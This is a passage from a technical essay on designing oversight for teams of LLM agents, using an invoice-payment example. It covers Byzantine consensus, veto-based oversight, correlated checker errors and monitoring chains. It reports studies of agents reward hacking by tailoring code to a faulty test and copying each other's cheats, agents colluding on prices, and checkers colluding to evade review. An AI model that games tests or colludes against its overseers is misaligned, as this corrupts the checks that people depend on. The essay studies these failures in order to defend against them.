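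When the leader becomes unreachable, the others move to the next term and elect a new one. Any agent can win, including one that missed the latest rounds, whereas Raft would not elect such an agent. The new leader therefore asks a majority of the agents for the last set of answers each has stored, takes the most recent set and continues from there. No answer leaves the group until a majority has stored the set containing it, so the new leader is bound to find it.

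Ruan and colleagues prove that a later answer is never worse than an earlier one, even after a change of leader. The proof assumes that an agent shown several answers will produce one at least as good as the best of them, but their own test casts doubt on this assumption. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 alone was right 70% of the time. The much weaker Llama 3.1-8B improved from 3% to 54.4% after seeing DeepSeek-R1's answers, but on at least 15% of the problems it saw a correct answer and still finished with a wrong one.

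Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster than the systems Ruan and colleagues compared it with, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5%. It was faster because it stopped as soon as enough agents agreed, so the result is not evidence about changing leaders. The timings show why Raft's timeouts won't work unaltered. On AIME, the fastest model took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. A timeout of 300 milliseconds would remove any leader that paused to think, while one long enough for the slowest model would leave a crashed leader in place for more than six minutes. The harness could send heartbeats for the leader, but they would show only that the program was running. Aegean, like Raft, handles only failures in which an agent stops, so its guarantees don't cover a dishonest leader.

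### Leading by request

In *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe Trusted MultiLLMN, which accounts for the possibility of dishonest leaders. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe it as appointing a different leader in each round. But according to Luo and colleagues, the leader is whichever model receives the user's request, so leadership rotates only if users send their requests to different models.

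The leader writes an answer and sends it to the other models. Each of them writes its own answer and votes for the leader's unless it considers its own better. The leader's answer passes if its supporters hold more than two-thirds of the voting weight, and a second vote confirms it. The weight that model $i$, when it leads, gives to model $j$ is

$$W_{i,j}=\alpha A_{i,j}+\beta B_{i,j},\qquad \alpha+\beta=1,$$

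where $A$ is model $j$'s share of the total score for answer quality and $B$ is its share of the total score for trustworthiness. The leader updates both after each round.

Unequal weights can undo the protection that a quorum gives. The starting quality weights came from 15 volunteers' ratings of ten models and ranged from 0.027 for SparkDesk V4.0 to 0.206 for Qwen 2.5. If quality alone decided the weights, the top five models would hold 74% and could pass an answer without the other five. Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o would together hold 38%, enough to block every decision if they became unreliable. With equal votes, blocking would take four of the ten models. The trust scores are meant to correct for this, but Luo and colleagues drew them from an assumed distribution in their simulations rather than measuring them. A dishonest leader could presumably also favor its allies, since each leader sets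 the weights for its own round.

### Two bad agents out of seven

Suppose that two of seven agents are Byzantine and every decision needs a quorum of five. If the agents take turns leading in a fixed order, at most two Byzantine agents can lead in a row.

If the harness instead picks a leader at random each term, the chance of a good one is 5/7 every time. The average number of terms until a good leader takes over, counting that leader's own term, is

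$$\frac{1}{5/7}=\frac{7}{5}=1.4.$$

There is no limit on bad luck, however. Three bad leaders in a row have probability $(2/7)^3=8/343$, or about 2.3%. Here is how the two methods compare if the fixed order is itself drawn at random at the start:

| First terms all have bad leaders | New random draw each term | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| One term | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Two terms | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| Three terms | 2.3% | 0% |

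A fixed order gives shorter waits, but an attacker can see which agent leads next and prepare for it. A random draw hides the next leader, as long as no agent controls the draw.

Under either method, bad agents lead two-sevenths of the time in the long run, which is also the probability that a permanent lead picked at random would be bad. But rotation makes it more likely that a bad agent leads at some point. Over five terms with random draws, that chance is $1-(5/7)^5$, or 81%, compared with 29% for a permanent lead. If a single term is long enough to send €18,400 to a fraudster, rotation makes the theft more likely. Rotation limits damage only when the damage builds up over time, or when a bad leader can't do anything irreversible in one term because the payment also needs other agents' approval.

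The invoice team couldn't rotate the lead among all seven agents, because a reviewer or auditor that took a turn as lead would later have to check its own directives. The reviewer and auditor could vote on replacing the lead, but only the current lead and the four workers would be candidates. If both bad agents were among these five, the average wait for a good lead with random draws would rise to 5/3 terms, and the chance of three bad leads in a row would rise to 6.4%.

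### Doing without a leader

Jo and Park object to having a leader at all. If several bad leaders follow one another, the group has to start again each time, and each attempt is slow because it requires calling language models. A group may also accept a mediocre answer. Suppose seven agents' answers differ in quality and the leader's is fourth best. The three agents with worse answers vote for it, and the leader's own vote gives it a majority, although three agents had better answers.

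In an alternative called DecentLLMs, all the workers answer at once, and a separate group of evaluators scores each answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines each answer's scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of absurd scores can't move this point far. The system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

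DecentLLMs got 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions right, compared with 64 for a leader who needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one who needs a majority. It took about 221 seconds to decide however many bad agents there were, while leader-based systems took steadily longer with each one. Both comparisons are biased against leader-based systems. For accuracy, Jo and Park assumed that the leader always had the worst answer that could still win the vote. For speed, they assumed that all the bad leaders came first. If leaders are drawn at random, that becomes steadily less likely as the number of bad leaders grows.

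The method depends on how honest and accurate the evaluators are. In Jo and Park's test, DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer with eight honest evaluators and six dishonest ones, but failed when they added a seventh dishonest one. Honest evaluators were also fallible. In the same example, a wrong answer scored 83.0 and the winning answer 88.2.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, also use no separate evaluators. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores its own answer and those it receives. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers that score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. $F$ is the number of unreliable neighbors the designer wants to allow for.

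Lee and colleagues compared Self-Anchored Consensus with CP-WBFT, a method that gives more weight to confident answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented CP-WBFT in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* and reported that it performed well even when six of seven agents (85.7%) were faulty. It failed when Lee and colleagues had the bad agents claim complete confidence. In one test, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries worked on problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents were right on 93.3% of the problems with Self-Anchored Consensus and on 10.0% with CP-WBFT.

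A majority vote on the agents' first answers would have scored 100% rather than 93.3%, because four of the seven agents were honest and all four had solved every problem before any discussion. Discussion is more useful when some honest agents are weak. With small Qwen models on another set of math problems, the weaker agents' accuracy rose from 43% to 60% in one network layout, and the stronger agents' rose slightly. The method needs $n(1+2T)$ model calls for $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, so seven agents with six rounds make 91 calls per question, compared with seven for a majority vote.

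Both leaderless methods choose the best answer to a question that someone has already asked. They could replace a lead's judgment on a disputed payment, but the group would still need a lead to assign invoices to workers and notice when an invoice has been waiting for a week.

### Groups that never finish

Without a leader, the agents also have to decide when they are done. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with a very easy decision. Each agent starts with a number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on one of these starting numbers, with no agent preferring any of them. In each round, the agents propose numbers, explain their proposals and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

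Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, although none included a bad (Byzantine) agent. Failed groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Groups of 16 succeeded in 33.3% of runs, compared with 46.6% for groups of four. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that bad agents might be present, when there were none, cut their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Actual Byzantine agents lowered it further, again mainly by preventing groups from finishing.

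Both models were small, so the percentages probably understate what current agents can do. This kind of failure still matters for rotation, because a vote to replace a lead is also a group decision, and a group that can't finish voting keeps its current lead.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found a simple way to improve agreement in a similar game. They used an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 15 honest agents and a growing number of bad ones. The groups often failed to agree even when there were few enough bad agents that, according to classical theory, a reliable method exists. They then added a filter in code. With $B$ bad agents, the filter removed the $B$ highest and $B$ lowest numbers before each honest agent saw the proposals. Agreement rose to about 100%. In one set of ten trials with two bad agents, it rose from 10% to 100%. The filter also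 worked when it was set for six bad agents but there were only four, two or none.

The bad agents in this test pushed toward the extremes, which the filter removes, but Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler adversary could stay within the honest range. The filter also needs values it can sort, and reasons for approving a payment can't be sorted numerically. But code can reliably count votes, run timers and number terms, so an invoice team that rotates its lead should leave those jobs to the harness and ask the agents only for their votes.

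### Breaking up pairs

Governments and companies move officials between posts and change their outside auditors partly because people who have known each other for a long time can trade favors more easily. A bribe is a safer investment if the same official will also handle the next application. It is less clear that this applies to AI agents. Luo, Jo and Lee and their coauthors measured how well groups reach decisions when some members are bad, but not whether two agents become more lenient with each other over time.

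Most of what an agent knows about another agent is text in its context or saved notes. A reviewer that can see it has approved 40 of worker B's proposals may check the 41st less carefully. The company could prevent this by starting the reviewer with an empty context for each invoice, which an employer can't do with a person, but the reviewer would also forget any useful suspicions about worker B.

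Rotation would help when leniency depends on which two agents are paired, but not when a whole group of agents shares the same bias. In the elections that Del Giudice and colleagues studied, agents sided with others that had the same family label, so replacing one agent with another that had the same label would change nothing.

Rotating the lead does not stop a reviewer from favoring a particular worker. That requires changing reviewers, and the invoice team has only one. If it had three and the harness picked one at random for each proposal, a worker would get the same reviewer twice in a row a third of the time. The harness should pick the reviewer after the worker submits its proposal. Otherwise the worker could hold back a doubtful invoice until the reviewer who favors it was on duty.

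A direct test of rotation would compare two groups with the same agents and tasks, one with a fixed supervisor and one whose supervisor changes on a schedule. Faulkner and colleagues' comparison of elected and permanent leaders comes fairly close, but voters chose the elected leaders, so the gain from elections may have come from having better leaders rather than from changing them.

### What a handover costs

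A new lead doesn't have the old one's context. Raft and Aegean pass on the record of what the group has accepted, which is enough for a database or a math problem. An invoice lead also has context that isn't in any record, such as why it gave a certain supplier's bills to worker C, and it can't pass this on if it has crashed.

If the outgoing lead is still running, it can write a handover note, but the new lead then has to rely on that note. In tests by Xie and colleagues, models acting as committee chairs often dropped the limits that witnesses had placed on their claims. If each note has a 90% chance of keeping a given warning, the warning has only a 53% chance of surviving six handovers. The new lead should therefore get the original messages as well as a summary, and unresolved warnings should stay attached to the invoice, where no lead can delete them.

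Short terms also make it unclear who is in charge of what. One lead may assign the €18,400 invoice, the next may receive the worker's question about the account number, and a third may see the payment approved. Each could reasonably assume that another has dealt with the question. Marking every directive with its term number at least shows afterwards who gave it. Letting each lead keep its cases until they are closed would solve more of the problem, but a dishonest lead would keep its cases too.

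Rotation has these drawbacks even if the new lead is no better than the old one. All the calculations for seven agents assume that two are bad and that the other five behave differently. Castro and Liskov made the same assumption about their machines, and advised giving each one different software, a different password and a different administrator to make it true. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the first lead accepts a forged letter about a changed account number, a copy that takes over and reads the same letter will probably accept it too. Rotation among copies still helps after a crash, or when one agent's context has gone wrong and its successor starts with a clean one. To protect against errors of judgment, the company would need candidates built on different models.

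## How agents are made able to stop each other's errors

Replacing the lead may prevent later mistakes, but it won't stop a forged invoice already on its way to payment. Another agent has to be able to do that. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) shows how to count the agents that could have prevented a harm, and how to divide decisions so that there are enough of them.

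### Harms that nobody could have prevented

Mohsen and Naumov treat a group decision as a graph in which each node is a situation and each arrow leads to a situation that could come next. At most one agent controls each node, choosing which arrow to follow from it. The process ends at a node with no arrows leading out, and some of these end points are harmful. The graph may contain loops, for example when a reviewer sends a proposal back for revision.

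An agent's strategy is its choice of arrow at every node it controls. A strategy avoids harm from a given node if following it from there prevents the group from reaching any harmful end point, whatever the other agents do. An agent is counterfactually responsible for a harmful end point if it had such a strategy at some node on the path to that end point. The responsibility gap is the set of harmful end points for which no agent is responsible.

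In Mohsen and Naumov's example, three factories must each dump a load of pollutant into a lake. Factory 1 can reach lakes A and B, factory 2 lakes B and C, and factory 3 lakes C and A. If two loads go into the same lake, its fish die. Dead fish in any lake count as harm, so a factory can't avoid responsibility by moving the damage elsewhere.

If all three factories choose at the same moment, none of them is ever responsible. Whatever factory 1 does, for instance, the other two may both pick lake C. If they choose in order, there are eight possible sequences:

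| Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Factory 3 | Fish | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Die | Factory 3 |
| A | B | C | Survive | |
| A | C | A or C | Die | Nobody |
| B | B | A or C | Die | Nobody |
| B | C | A | Survive | |
| B | C | C | Die | Factory 3 |

Six of the eight sequences kill fish, and in four of those six nobody is responsible. For example, factory 2 isn't responsible when it picks lake C after factory 1 has picked A, because it had no safe choice. If it had picked B, factory 3 could still have poisoned lake A. But picking C does make it certain that some fish will die, and Mohsen and Naumov recognize that factory 2 is to blame in another sense, which philosophers call seeing to harm. This kind of blame can't provide a backup, because when agents act in turn, only one of them can remove the last chance of a good outcome.

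Putting several factories under one company closes the gap only if they are the right factories. A company that runs factories 1 and 2 can't guarantee safety, because factory 3 moves last and can still cause harm. But a company that runs factories 2 and 3 can adapt to whatever factory 1 does, so it is responsible for every harm.

### Several agents responsible for every harm

A mechanism has $k$-oversight if at least $k$ agents are responsible for every harm it can produce. With three factories, no division of control achieves more than 1-oversight.

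Mohsen and Naumov then add three more factories. Factory 4 reaches the same two lakes as factory 1, factory 5 the same as factory 2, and factory 6 the same as factory 3. The six act in order, and the fish in a lake now die only if all four factories on its shore dump there. AI agents decide for the factories, and the level of oversight depends on which agent has which factories:

| Factories under each agent | Oversight |
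|---|---|
| One agent with all six | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 | 2 |
| 1, 4 and 2, 5 and 3, 6 | 2 |
| 1, 5 and 2, 6 and 3, 4 | 3 |

The first three rows are Mohsen and Naumov's examples. In the two-agent version, the agent that moves first can put one load in each lake, so no lake can receive four. The agent that moves second can have each of its factories do the opposite of what the earlier factory on the same two lakes did.

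In the third row, suppose two of the first three loads went into lake A. Its fish will then die only if factories 4 and 6 both send their loads there. These factories belong to different agents, so either agent can prevent the deaths by refusing. The agent with factories 2 and 5 can't affect the lake because neither factory reaches it.

The last row has the same number of agents, but each has some influence over every lake. The agent with factories 1 and 5 can send the first load to lake B, which leaves lake A one load short. It can then send factory 5's load to whichever of lakes B and C factory 2 did not use. Each of those lakes needs loads from both factories, so neither fills up. The other two agents have matching strategies, so all three are responsible for every harm.

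### How to find the best arrangement

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control gives $k$-oversight, then some division among just $k$ agents does too. They also prove that an algorithm can find such a division, or show that none exists, in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size.

Both proofs rely on numbering the nodes. Harmful end points get 0 and safe ones get infinity. In a graph without loops, the number of any other node $u$ follows from the nodes $v$ one step ahead of it:

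$$\iota(u)=\min\Big(\max_v \iota(v),\ 1+\min_v \iota(v)\Big).$$

Mohsen and Naumov call this the irrecoverability index. A single step can lower it by at most 1, and every decision node has at least one arrow that doesn't lower it.

Suppose the starting node has a number of at least $k$, and each agent from 1 to $k$ controls every node with its own number. Each agent's strategy is to choose an arrow that doesn't lower the number. Any path to harm must descend to 0 by single steps, so at some point it goes from 3 to 2, for example. Agent 3 controls the node where that happens and, under its strategy, would have chosen another arrow. The same is true of every other agent, so each of the $k$ agents could have prevented the harm.

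The proof of the reverse direction starts with any arrangement that already has k-oversight and labels each node with the smallest number of agents responsible on any path from there to a harm. These labels have the same two properties as the index, and Mohsen and Naumov show that labels with those properties never exceed it. K-oversight is therefore impossible if the index at the start is below $k$. The starting index is 1 for the three factories and 3 for the six, so no arrangement of the six factories can do better than the last row of the table.

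### Three vetoes on one payment

In the invoice team, a wrong payment that settles is a harmful end point. Suppose the lead must assign every invoice, and the finance officer takes over any invoice that a worker refuses. The worker can refuse to propose the payment, the reviewer can block it, and the auditor can freeze it. Each of the three can stop the payment alone, so the team has 3-oversight.

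According to Mohsen and Naumov, a level of $k+1$ protects against $k$ colluding agents. Here, the auditor could still stop a worker and a reviewer who colluded. This goes further than separation of duties, which doesn't guarantee that each party could have prevented the harm.

A company can easily lower this number by accident. If it adds an express route that settles urgent invoices without the waiting period, the auditor cannot freeze them, and the team falls to 2-oversight. An attacker would presumably mark the forged invoice urgent to use this route. The team has only 2-oversight even if 99% of invoices still pass all three agents, because the definition covers every path and the weakest path sets the number.

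The worker also loses its veto if the lead can reassign an invoice the worker has refused. With both shortcuts in place, the reviewer is the only agent responsible for an invoice that goes through at the first attempt.

Vetoes also protect only against wrong actions, not against failures to act. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) illustrates this with the rule for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The president has to authorize a launch, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. Any of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if a launch happens. But none of them can guarantee a launch, so nobody is responsible if the missiles should have been launched and weren't.

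The same would be true of an honest supplier that never gets paid. Each of the three agents can hold up its invoice, but none can guarantee that it goes through. Naumov and Tao prove that someone is responsible whichever way the decision goes only if every path includes a point where one agent can force either result. They call this an elected dictatorship. For the invoice team, the natural choice is to let the finance officer make the final decision on any invoice an agent has held.

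Other work treats shared responsibility as a problem. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when agents act in turn, only elected dictatorships avoid making several agents responsible for the same decision. Avoiding shared responsibility conflicts with letting several agents stop an error, since three agents that can each stop a payment can also each blame the other two. A company that wants 3-oversight therefore needs another way to decide who answers for a failure.

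### Being able to stop a payment and knowing that it's wrong

The reviewer could have prevented every wrong payment by blocking every invoice. Under Mohsen and Naumov's definition, this is a strategy that avoids harm, but the company wouldn't want it because genuine invoices would be blocked too. To let those through and still stop the forged ones, the reviewer needs to know which are forged.

Naumov and Tao illustrate this problem with drawn straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one. One choice was certain to give him the result he wanted, but he couldn't know which, so it seems unfair to hold him responsible. Researchers have therefore proposed that an agent should count as responsible only if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome and knew what that strategy was. A reviewer that sees only a forged email and a supplier record altered to match it is in Bob's position.

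The agent also has to act on what it knows. An agent that notices a changed account number may let it pass because its job is to clear the queue, and designers may need penalties to prevent this. So 3-oversight gives only the maximum number of agents that can be relied on to stop a harm.

### When checkers miss the same things

Suppose each of the three agents misses 10% of forged invoices. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given forged invoice is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. If they always miss the same ones, the chance is 10%, because the second and third agents catch nothing that the first missed.

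Most teams probably fall somewhere between. A simple model assumes that for a share $\rho$ of invoices the three agents behave as one, and that otherwise they err independently. If each misses a share $p$, the chance that all three miss is

$$P=\rho p+(1-\rho)p^3,$$

and $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two agents' misses.

| Correlation | Forged invoices that all three miss |
|---|---|
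| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.39 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes a joint miss 11 times as likely. The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli converted the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

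$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2.$$

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about two independent judges. With this correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones, and the three invoice checkers would be equivalent to 1.7.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), while Kohli's model of independent judges predicted about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

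Kohli used questions on which people often disagree and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. The correlation for forged invoices could be quite different. But models also share errors on questions with clearer answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but these results suggest that they may share a larger proportion of them.

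### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also start to fail together because they read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to make the faulty test pass.

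Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Teams could start cheating without an example. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence included, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, and when Vaid left it out, 4 of 68 team agents did. The company could make the same mistake by telling its workers that any proposal with a matching purchase order is accepted.

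Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats, nearly all labeled rejected, and 59 of 172 still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method, and that rejecting it removes the permission but leaves the working code for them to copy.

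Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record labeled it as accepted. A note that an honest agent left in the record instead of the chat made almost no difference.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbors, with no labels and one planted cheater. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. But when single agents took on a new problem in the same conversation, the rate of repeat cheating was 70% among those that had earlier seen a cheat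 accepted, compared with 32% among those that had started with an empty record.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings. In a study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The experiments made cheating unusually attractive because honest code always failed a test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. An invoice worker, by contrast, can usually get a genuine bill paid without breaking a rule. But suppose a worker with a €20,000 limit splits a €30,000 bill in two to get it through, and the shared log lists both halves as paid. Other workers that read the log may start splitting bills too, and a reviewer that reads it may come to see split bills as normal.

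Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, though Vaid hasn't tested this. The company could keep them in a log that only the auditor reads.

### Agreement without discussion

Copies of a model often make the same choice even without an example to follow. In the workshop where Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group could build anything impressive, more than half chose one of two projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

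This can turn a small error of judgment into a large one. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and no way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model.

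Agents can also cooperate against the interests of the people who rely on them to compete. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods with the same costs, and told each to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

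Preventing the invoice team's worker and reviewer from talking may therefore not stop them from colluding. If the company judges both by how many invoices they clear, both gain when the reviewer is lenient. The worker can learn from the log which proposals the reviewer approves, much as the sellers learned from the listings. However, the sellers had a clear reason to collude, and a reviewer judged on the errors it caught would have less reason to do so.

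### Mixing model families

The obvious remedy for copies that think alike is to run each checker on a different model. The best evidence for this comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who compared 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Some models wrote solutions, and others judged whether to accept them. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit as

$$\text{gain}=\text{share of accepted solutions that are correct}-\text{share of all solutions that are correct}.$$

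The gain was largest when the judge came from a different model family than the solver and smallest when a model judged its own work. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, also found a benefit, but a clearly limited one. They repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defense program, but used AI coding tools from several companies to write the programs. They ran the 48 programs that passed a short screening test on a million test cases each. At least two programs failed together on 429 of these cases, while independent failures would have produced 115 such cases.

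Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The gain came from the worst programs, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times. At the 95th percentile, three programs were hardly better than one (419 failures against 429). Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Voting eliminated errors that only one program in a group made, but not this mistake when two of the three shared it.

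The evidence against relying on a mix of model families is also substantial. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families but provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models achieved less than half the improvement expected if the models were independent. Models from different companies learn from overlapping data, so a difference in company is weak evidence of independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends using models' behavior to estimate how closely they are related.

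Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested mixed teams on three jobs. In one, agents reviewed code over five rounds. Teams produced up to 50% fewer security flaws overall, but certain flaws became more common in code that the reviewers considered ready to use, and mixing model families didn't prevent this. In another, four agents assessed job applicants and read each other's assessments. When one agent received biased instructions for two rounds, the bias spread to the others and persisted after the instructions were removed. It also spread when every agent ran on a different model.

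These results conflict less than they seem to, because the judges in Lu and colleagues' study and the programs that voted worked alone, while the hiring agents could influence each other. Using different models can't keep agents' errors independent if the agents then persuade each other of the same view. The invoice company should probably mix model families anyway, since it costs little, and have each checker record its verdict before it sees the others'. It shouldn't rely on multiplying the three miss rates to estimate how often all three checkers will miss the same error.

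### Giving checkers different evidence

Three different models that read the same forged record may all believe it. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, count how many separate faults it would take to mislead enough reviewers to approve an action. They call this number the structural epistemic cut, $\kappa_E$. If approval takes $m$ votes and no single fault can reach more than $r$ reviewers, then

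$$\left\lceil \frac{m}{r}\right\rceil\le\kappa_E\le m,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The invoice team makes a wrong payment only if all three agents let it through, so $m=3$. If all three look up the account in the same supplier record, then $r=3$, and one altered record is enough to cause a wrong payment even though the team has 3-oversight. If the auditor instead asks the bank who owns the account, a fraudster has to corrupt two sources.

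He and Yu prove that adding reviewers doesn't help if the number of votes needed stays the same. A company that requires three approvals out of five gains nothing on their measure of protection by appointing two more reviewers. The measure covers only the faults the designer lists, so it overstates protection if the list omits weaknesses shared by a whole model family. They support the idea with proofs and with simulations in which they programmed the faults themselves.

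Even a copy of the same model can be a useful checker if it works from separate evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the benefit to the checker's narrower task and different starting point. The checker has the same tools as the agent that did the work, but uses them to test one claim. For example, a checker that only has to find out who owns an account is more likely to look it up than an agent that also has to match quantities, tax and delivery dates.

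But when agents have separate evidence, one of them may hold the only fact that matters. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups running on most of the models Anthropic tested usually failed such tasks. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes how to build these tests for AI agents. A single agent given all the facts must be able to solve the task, so a group's failure shows that its members didn't pool what they knew.

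People do badly at this too. According to *Consilience* (2026), an analysis of many earlier studies found that human groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone already has than on facts only some members have. Anthropic notes that members who know the decisive fact either never mention it or don't press it once the others seem to agree. Telling agents to trust their colleagues more is a risky fix, because they would also trust dishonest colleagues more.

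A veto lets an agent stop an error without persuading the others. If the auditor learns from the bank that the account belongs to a stranger, it can freeze the €18,400 payment, whereas in a vote the worker and the reviewer could outvote it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can discard correct answers. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

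Giving each agent a veto increases false alarms. If each of the three agents wrongly stops 5% of genuine invoices, independently of the others, together they hold up $1-0.95^3$, or 14.3%. With 200 genuine invoices a week, the finance officer would have about 29 to sort out. The company could reduce this number by using the more expensive checks selectively. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes this approach with panels of AI judges, accepting most of their approvals but checking them against evidence when the judges are likely to miss the same errors. Similarly, the invoice team could call the bank when an account number has changed, but rely on the ordinary checks for a repeat order to a familiar account.

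## Rules, rewards and penalties for agents that check others

The worker, the reviewer and the auditor can each stop a bad payment, but only if they read the invoice. Reading it takes tokens and time, and because most invoices are genuine, an agent that approves everything unread is right nearly every time. The company could appoint a fourth agent to catch agents that do this, but the fourth agent could also approve everything without checking.

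### Who guards the guardians

If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz (2007) traces this problem to two ancient writers in his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* In Plato's *Republic*, a character calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. But the Roman poet Juvenal, writing about husbands who have their wives watched, asked who would watch the watchers.

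Economists often design rules as though the players could make only permitted moves. Hurwicz includes illegal moves too, and counts a rule as enforced only if breaking it is less attractive than obeying it. He thinks Juvenal's problem of who will guard the guards is less serious than it looks. Some rules need no guard because a device enforces them, such as a parking-lot exit that slashes the tires of anyone who shouldn't be using it. And some people in authority are honest and discipline those below them. An agent team can have both a software gate that the agents can't edit and a finance officer who wants the right suppliers paid.

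Hurwicz also proposed arranging the guardians in a ring instead of a chain. B monitors A, C monitors how well B does this, and A monitors C. Every guardian is watched, but each has some influence over its own watcher, so the three could agree to leave each other alone.

This kind of bargain can also make a chain of monitors fail. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) assumes that guardians have no ethical motives and that any two neighbors in the chain can make a corrupt deal to avoid a punishment. Monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. This gives a company a reason to include at least one link that doesn't bargain, such as ordinary code or a person outside the team.

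### Errors planted for the checker to find

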